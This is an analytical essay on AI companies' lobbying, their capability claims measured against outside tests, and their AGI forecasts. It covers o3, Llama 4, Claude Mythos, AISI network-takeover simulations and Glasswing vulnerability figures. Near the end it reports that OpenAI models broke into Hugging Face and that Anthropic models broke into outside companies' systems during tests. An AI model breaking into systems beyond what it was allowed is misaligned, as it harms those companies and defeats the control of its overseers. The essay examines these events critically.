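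Anthropic's finances support one of the critics' premises better than I expected. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which equals about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic can only meet these commitments if it grows enormously or raises much more money, and either is easier if people expect AI to become far more powerful.

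### The two submissions of March 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic sent their recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan a week apart. Both presented AI as a contest with China and asked for more electricity and faster government purchasing, but they differed on most other points.

| | Anthropic, March 6 | OpenAI, March 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | AGI is approaching, and China aims to overtake America by 2030 |
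| Chips | Restrict Nvidia's H20, tighten rules on smaller orders, spend more on enforcement | End limits on chip sales to trusted countries, add countries to that group, seek bans on Huawei chips |
| State laws | No request for preemption | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary federal program |
| Testing | Build up government testing, and require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary testing through a single federal office |
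| Energy and finance | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Tax credits, loans and other federal support |

Anthropic based its energy request on a forecast that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, which it multiplied by the number of leading developers. An official who expected progress to stall would have no reason to build that much. OpenAI relied more on the rivalry with China. It argued that state AI laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies, and that copyright limits help China because Chinese developers will ignore them. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) described this argument as central to the submission.

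OpenAI made at least one claim about a rival that went beyond the evidence it gave. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled", but supported this mainly by noting that Chinese law can force the company to hand over data. Being subject to a government's laws is different from being run by that government, and a Chinese hedge fund had founded and financed DeepSeek.

Anthropic described DeepSeek's R1 more cautiously than its interests required. It wanted tighter chip controls, and a frightening Chinese model would have helped its case. But it wrote that R1 itself didn't show capabilities that directly threatened national security. It complained instead that R1 would answer most questions about biological weapons even when the user was plainly malicious.

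The NonZero Newsletter has suggested a test of whether alarm about China comes from lobbying goals. If it does, the companies that play up the threat most should also lobby hardest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's submissions partly fit this prediction. OpenAI brought up China in every proposal and asked for more favors, while Anthropic mentioned China much less, mostly in connection with chips. But Nvidia also lobbies hard, and it plays the threat down. A better test would be whether each company's view of China matches its financial interest. All three companies' views do, but that doesn't tell us which of them is wrong.

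The Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for faster permits for AI infrastructure, fewer regulatory barriers, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and faster government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own, including those on infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing. The company still wanted strict export controls and rules on transparency.

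Neither company can take much credit for the parts they both liked, because many companies that had never mentioned AGI made the same requests to the administration. Just Security compared submissions from across industry and found that they converged on energy, infrastructure, domestic adoption and federal preemption of state laws. Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, were among those worried about state laws.

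### Chips

Export controls are the best place to look for the influence of AGI talk, because the case for them depends heavily on timing. Giving up billions in chip sales to delay China by a year makes sense if AGI is two years away and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. If AGI is decades away, China has time to develop its own chips, and the controls may only speed that up.

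Belief in AGI probably helped produce the controls of October 2022. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's policy, and traces the work to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and Anthropic was a year old. The persuasion came mostly from researchers, think tanks and a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, rather than from companies selling chatbots. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded some of the think tanks. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

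In March 2025, Anthropic's Amodei and Clark planned to meet Trump administration officials and congressional Republicans to make the same case for stronger controls, according to Axios (2025). That June, Clark told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" and that America could win the race to build it (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*).

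One of Anthropic's main targets was the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's best chips for training a model from scratch but very good at generating text. That matters because developers now improve their models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the good ones. Some countries could also order fewer than 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted closer review of these orders because it worried that smugglers would use them to get chips.

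Nvidia argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also opposed stronger controls. Sacks took their side. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

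Anthropic seemed to be getting what it wanted for a few months after the administration required licenses for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales to China. But in July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licenses, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. The administration had also scrapped the Biden rule that sorted countries into tiers, though Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted to amend it. OpenAI lost less than Anthropic from this because it had asked the government to lift its limits on sales to friendly countries.

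The Biden and Trump administrations both believed in a race with China but reached nearly opposite conclusions about chips, largely because they disagreed about what the race was for. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first, while Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Anthropic needed the officials deciding chip policy to share its AGI timeline, but they didn't.

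Disbelief in AGI can't be the whole explanation. Trump was also negotiating with Beijing over trade, and Nvidia had good access to the White House, having given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI's Altman gave the same amount, so donations of that size don't explain why one company got what it wanted and another didn't.

The controls would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors and might leave Nvidia with more chips to sell in America. But by campaigning against Nvidia, Anthropic annoyed the company that makes the chips it needs and contradicted the president's advisers. If it had been exaggerating to win government favor, it would have talked about exports and American dominance, which the White House clearly preferred to hear about by 2025.

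### State laws and campaign money

OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let a federal office test their models be protected from state laws on frontier model safety, such as SB 1047. This request was narrower than its mention of 781 state bills suggested, since most of those bills had little to do with frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) pointed out that broad preemption could override all of those bills at once.

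The same request had come with warnings about China the year before. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047 because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people would use them. We don't know whether the warnings about China influenced his decision.

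Congress was less helpful. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, even though Republicans had partisan reasons to pass the bill intact. California enacted an AI law, SB 53, that September. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't override them as an act of Congress can. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal law that would override some state AI laws, so the issue was evidently still unsettled.

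The senators had heard the AGI and China arguments many times, but they rejected the ban after governors, parents' groups and other opponents from both parties objected. Warnings about China help politicians justify what they already want to do, but here they were less persuasive than voters' complaints about products their children were using.

Some of the industry then turned to elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It had raised more than $100 million by the time Transformer described it. That was about fifty times what the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI under the frontier AI agreement. The group supports candidates who favor a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it says would help China overtake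 the United States in AI. Meta started two super PACs, one of them for California. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

The donors, including Brockman, will spend far more to influence regulation than the Pentagon has so far paid for their models. These sums suggest that they think a lot is at stake, and that they don't trust alarming speeches about AGI or China to win over Congress on their own.

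### What persuaded the officials

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get almost any proposal through by linking it to China. The Action Plan partly supports her claim. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and does not mention AGI. The Pentagon's July announcement also mentioned adversaries. When the Trump administration gave companies what they wanted in 2025, its official explanations usually mentioned China but not AGI.

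But politicians don't always give the real reason for a decision. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. These men didn't need OpenAI to persuade them that AI should have fewer rules and more electricity. OpenAI may have written so much about China in March 2025 because it already knew its readers' views.

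That would make the submission a commercial distortion even if it changed nobody's mind. OpenAI chose the facts about China that suited its requests, and a reader would have concluded that nearly every American regulation helped China. Officials who already agreed had little reason to look for the facts OpenAI left out. The harm is hard to measure because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 if the submission had been more balanced.

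Claims about AGI were much less effective in Washington that year. Anthropic, which made the most specific ones, failed to stop the sale of H20 chips and was soon at odds with the White House over state laws. Nvidia got permission to sell its chips with arguments about trade and American influence. The only federal money that came with the 2025 agreements went in equal amounts to companies with quite different forecasts, and it mostly paid for work that AI could already do.

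## Company capability claims against outside tests

An agency that buys AI for everyday work needs to know how good today's models are, and can ignore the arguments about when AGI will arrive. The first claims it hears about the models usually come from the company selling them. Outsiders have now checked enough of these claims to show how they tend to be wrong.

### Three claims that shrank

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. No other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and Epoch AI, the research institute that had built FrontierMath, found that the model solved about 10%.

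Both numbers could be accurate. OpenAI got the December score by letting the model use a lot of computing power on each question, and the o3 it later sold was a different version, built to be faster and cheaper. Epoch had also added problems to the benchmark in the meantime. OpenAI's December chart included a lower score close to Epoch's, but people repeated the 25% figure. This was selective publication, because OpenAI led with a result that no customer could reproduce with the product it later sold.

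OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. FrontierMath was therefore not quite an outside test, although Epoch published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's.

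By December 2025, within a year of the 25% claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving about 40% of the problems in the benchmark's original difficulty tiers.

In April 2025 Meta announced that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, as it mentioned in the small print. When LMArena ranked the version people could download, it came in around 32nd. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies five months before the announcement, so an agency that chose Maverick for its ranking would have got a different model from the one ranked second.

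Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how companies used LMArena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before the launch, and that companies could publish their best score and withhold the rest. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. Still, publishing only the best of many scores tends to inflate the result, even if nobody fakes a vote. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved a score by 10 points in either direction, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

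In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times that the model's results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun had left Meta to start his own company, so he may have been glad to embarrass his former colleagues. But if he is right, the fudging was deliberate, which is closer to lying than anything OpenAI did with o3.

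The third claim was discredited within a day or two. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that others had already published.

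Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood a colleague. Wishful thinking is the most likely explanation, because someone trying to deceive people would be unlikely to choose a claim that the keeper of the list could quickly refute. Weil announced a result that flattered his company's product before asking an expert. Here too, the models soon caught up with the claim. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes machine-checkable proofs, solved Erdős problem 728, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done it more or less autonomously.

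Outsiders could correct these claims quickly because they had the product, the votes or the published papers. They had much less evidence to check when Anthropic announced a model it wouldn't let the public use.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

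Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers got similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that the new capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and it offered to help governments assess the risks. Officials took its claim about the model's capabilities seriously.

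At first, outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic said about the software flaws it had found. Anthropic said that more than 99% of them were still unpatched and that publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of the flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint of a document. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can check whether the description matches the hash. This prevents the company from inventing a finding later and backdating it, but it can't show that a flaw is real or serious.

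Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had extrapolated its figure of thousands of severe flaws from only 198 reports that people had reviewed. It also noted that in one test of about 7,000 pieces of open-source software, Mythos had found crashes in about 600 and severe vulnerabilities in ten. A week after the announcement, the security firm VulnCheck looked for the flaws in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, which are numbered as CVEs. It found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and just one explicitly credited to Glasswing.

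The sample of 198 reports is large enough to be useful evidence. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the margin of error on the 89% would be four or five percentage points, whether the full list had two thousand entries or twenty thousand. The bigger concerns are that the sample may not have been random and that the reviewers were Anthropic's own contractors.

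### AISI's simulated attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos by then, and it published the model's failures as well as its successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

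Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to get through many stages in a row. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that ends in a complete takeover. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also made. On a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the office-computer sections and never finished.

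Some reporters found these results disappointing. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that Mythos "only" finished in 3 of 10 attempts and fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that the victim doesn't notice the failures. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in first. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

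AISI confirmed that Mythos was a real advance, but it didn't confirm Anthropic's comparison with people. It estimated how long a person would take to complete the attack without having a range of security professionals attempt it. A model that finishes a 20-hour job three times in ten might be better or worse than the typical professional.

A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

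With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap as large as 6 against 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The Last Ones alone therefore doesn't show whether the newer Mythos was better than the older one or GPT-5.5. Cooling Tower provides some evidence that the newer Mythos was better, because no other model had finished it.

AISI also had trouble measuring how much better the new models were, because its tests were becoming too easy. It has a separate set of tasks with known or estimated human completion times, and the longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI had deliberately limited how much text the model could process, so these results give only a lower limit on its ability.

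New models also kept exceeding the trends that AISI had measured. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that faster trend. AISI had fitted these trends to past results and warned against reading them as predictions. But even though AISI has no commercial interest in the models, an official who had extended either trend into the spring would have underestimated the new ones.

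### Two versions and a seven-month lead

By May, critics were saying Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released more widely without catastrophe. Defenders said Mythos was far ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June 11 review of the public evidence, showed that the two sides were often talking about different models.

Anthropic had given some testers an early version of Mythos Preview, while the partners in Project Glasswing got a stronger one in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. A critic who quoted a test of that version reported the result correctly but was wrong to apply it to the model Glasswing's partners were using. Readers could easily miss the difference because Anthropic had given both versions the same name. The Llama 4 case also involved two versions, but its public score came from the stronger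 one. Many of the first public scores for Mythos came from the weaker version, so the confusion made Anthropic's product look worse.

Both models had also scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, which added to the confusion. Models with near-perfect scores on an easy test may differ greatly in ability, and it takes a harder test to show the difference.

To get around this, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index and fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. The April version of Mythos reached its score about seven months earlier than expected from that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

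Those intervals overlap a little, so the index alone doesn't rule out the critics' view. The individual benchmark results are harder to reconcile with that view. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that academic researchers had recently built. ExploitBench uses 41 known and already patched flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 21 of them, and no other model with the same standard tools achieved it on any. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws in widely used software, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

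Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, and Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. It gave its ExploitBench results and full transcripts to the researchers who built that test, and they verified them. Epoch says that much of the jump in its index came from four tests: these two benchmarks, AISI's simulations, and one that Anthropic helped develop. Only AISI's simulations are strictly outside tests. Their results point in the same direction as the others, which is a good reason to believe that Mythos was well ahead of earlier models. But the seven-month figure depends partly on results that Anthropic produced.

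Even if the seven-month figure is accurate, both camps could cite it. It is a big jump in a field that was already progressing fast, but a short lead, because competitors who only kept to the earlier trend would have matched Mythos before the end of the year.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was exceptional at finding software flaws and at exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program, such as a failure to check incoming data. Exploiting it means using that mistake to gain something, such as control of the computer. Many flaws are very hard to exploit, so someone who can find a hundred may be able to exploit only one.

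Almost all the benchmark evidence is about exploiting software flaws. The model usually starts with a known flaw and is tested on what it can do with it. Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so evidence that models can find flaws has to come from the real world.

Epoch AI (2026) tracked the serious flaws that 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, added to the public catalog. The monthly total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. By July it had reached about 2,500, roughly five times the monthly record from before Mythos.

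But other things changed in April besides Mythos. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, OpenAI started a similar program, and the publicity led many more people to look for vulnerabilities. The extra searching could have raised the number found even if the tools were no better. Epoch thinks better tools almost certainly account for part of the increase, but it can't say how much.

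A direct test would be to give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same code, then count the real flaws each one finds. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That is impressive, especially since Mozilla thought the flaws worth fixing. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla put as much time and computing power into the earlier search.

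Epoch also cites a claim by Aisle, a security startup, that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a huge program, and Aisle sells a rival tool, but its claim still suggests that other models could have found some of these flaws.

### What happened with curl

The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a free program that moves data over the internet and runs on more than 30 billion devices. Its developers had already used several AI scanners on it. In May, curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities, but his team confirmed only one, which was minor. He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than earlier tools had.

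Those earlier tools had still left flaws to find, contrary to what someone defending Anthropic might argue. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later update fixed 18 more flaws that a community effort found after the Mythos scan. Four were of medium severity, more serious than the one Mythos had found, and one dated from 2001. Aisle's system found several of them. By late November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

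The curl result shows that Mythos could examine important software and miss dozens of real flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the claim about "all but the most skilled humans", at least for finding flaws in code that experts have already reviewed many times. The result doesn't prove that other tools were better than Mythos. By the time those flaws were found, many people were searching curl, probably for longer than Mythos had, and a large group will usually find more than a single scan.

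In late October, curl signed up for a free scanning service that Anthropic had just launched. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first delivery contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities. His team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backward, so the recommended change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

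Stenberg judged the reports less harshly than the figure of 5 out of 45 would suggest. He said they were of high quality, since 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but that they were "way too eager" to call the problems vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and Stenberg's project had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't say which model runs the service, so the result isn't direct evidence against Mythos.

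Epoch concluded in June that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It said Mythos's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Later evidence casts doubt on the advantage in judgment.

### How serious the flaws were

In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time in a smaller sample. By late May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. Most of the reviewers worked for six independent security firms that Anthropic had brought in. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them.

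Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated software flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers did. Of the flaws both had scored, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their programs, so they can tell when an attacker could never reach a flaw. But they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

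These three figures come from different sets of flaws and measure slightly different things. Still, the ratings tend to be lower the further the rater is from Anthropic. We would expect this pattern if the model's severity ratings are too high and people close to the project tend to accept them, even if nobody is lying. Garrity suspects that Claude was just using a generic scoring method without advice from specialists.

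Anthropic's headline claim of "thousands" of serious flaws still holds after the correction. If 62.4% of the 6,202 are as serious as the model rated them, the total would be nearly 3,900. Even at the maintainers' rate of 51.3%, it would be about 3,200. Reviewers had individually confirmed 1,094 by late May, so the claim still relied on extrapolation seven weeks after Anthropic made it. In April, Anthropic had presented an estimate as a finding, though the estimate was apparently a decent one.

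Anthropic and its partners claimed to have found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May, but this claim is harder to assess. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling anyone how they found a problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

### Fixed and unfixed

VulnCheck has used Anthropic's public dashboard and ledger of open-source findings to argue that Glasswing has been a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had reached the maintainers without being marked fixed. Earlier in the year, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project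 Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data".

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. These are the figures as of November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
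| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

Cornelißen explains the gap between the last two rows. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered its report, while VulnCheck counted only the entries that the ledger labels "fixed". VulnCheck also divided its 217 fixed entries by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. That total includes candidates that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix. Anthropic's 629 patched flaws are 12% of those reported to maintainers.

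The trend also depends on the measure. VulnCheck said that only 15 more flaws were fixed between early September and early November. On Anthropic's dashboard, the number patched rose by 208 over about the same period, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its reports with advertisements for its products, so it has a commercial incentive to attract attention. Its numbers were accurate, but it chose the ones least flattering to Anthropic, much as companies often choose the figures that flatter them most.

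Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% covers only the flaws that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic discloses this on its dashboard and says that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without that outside review. The 94.2% alone would probably mislead readers into thinking that maintainers had accepted nearly all the reports.

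The low rate of fixes undermines the hope that Glasswing would quickly make the world's software safer. With a fix rate of twelve percent after seven months, a long list of known flaws remains, and the outside firms haven't had time to look at most of the candidates. But the low rate doesn't show that Mythos is bad at finding flaws, since most open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

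VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It traced 442 cataloged flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. An earlier report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the capabilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he added that the risk wasn't imaginary.

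This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic warned about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos, but it had kept Mythos from them, so the count is a weak test of that warning. The count should also be low if Glasswing worked, because flaws that defenders find and fix first should rarely be used in attacks. Attackers also often take months to start using a published flaw.

### Which way the errors run

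Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has held up well. AISI confirmed a clear advance with tests that Anthropic didn't run, and the stronger version of the model did even better. The claim that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws was probably true, but Mythos rated too many of them as serious. It is unclear whether Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws for the same money, and the curl result suggests that it improved less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Nobody has published a direct test of Anthropic's comparison with "all but the most skilled humans", or of whether Mythos could defeat an alert and well-equipped defender.

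Real incidents involving other models have since filled part of that last gap. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside companies' systems several times during tests, without needing complex vulnerabilities. Evidently, some real systems are no harder to break into than AISI's simulated ones.

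In these cases, outsiders corrected the o3 score, Maverick's ranking, the Erdős claim and the severity ratings, and all four had been wrong or misleading in the company's favor. If the errors were innocent and random, some should have made the product look worse. Four cases are too few to measure the bias, but they fit what the companies' critics would predict.

The known errors are also a biased sample. Mathematicians and rival firms rush to check a company's boasts, but they have no claim to check when it keeps quiet about an ability. So even if companies understated their models' abilities as often as they exaggerated them, the known errors would mostly be exaggerations.

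Later models also tend to gain the kinds of abilities that companies exaggerated. OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath was misleading about the version of o3 on sale in April 2025, but models on sale by that December scored higher. An AI model solved an open Erdős problem three months after Weil wrongly said that a model had solved ten. An official who caught both mistakes and concluded that AI couldn't do such things would have been wrong within a year.

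## Company timelines against what happened

A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, whereas outside tests can settle what a model does today. By December 2026, several of the companies' best-known forecasts had reached their dates. These forecasts show how well calibrated the companies' leaders are and whether their mistakes tend to be profitable for the companies.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
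|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, early January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Right for programming, wrong for most other work |
| Altman, January 20, 2025 | "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month" | February 2025 | Right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code "in three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic itself got there about a year late |
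| Amodei, March 2025 | "in twelve months, we may be in a world where" AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached, though he said only "may" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open; close in mathematics, further off in general computer work |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Right |
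| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" that OpenAI has an intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. Reuters reported it in April 2024, a month before his company xAI announced raising $6 billion. In 2020 he had told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. When each deadline passed, AI still failed at many jobs that ordinary professionals do.

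### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his forecasts about code on March 10, 2025, four days after Anthropic sent its recommendations to the White House. He was speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank whose members include many current and former officials. In the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought the world would be there "in three to six months", but that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure. He also called export controls on chips "quite essential".

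Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code everywhere, the forecast failed badly. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the forecast had held up. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but later surveys also fall well short of 90%. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports the 47% figure from a JetBrains survey of developers, a year and a half after Amodei spoke. According to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026), nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

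The most charitable interpretation is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopted that interpretation in October 2025 and still concluded that he was wrong. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. A few teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might have been near 90% if the count included scripts that someone runs once and deletes, but few people would have understood Amodei that way.

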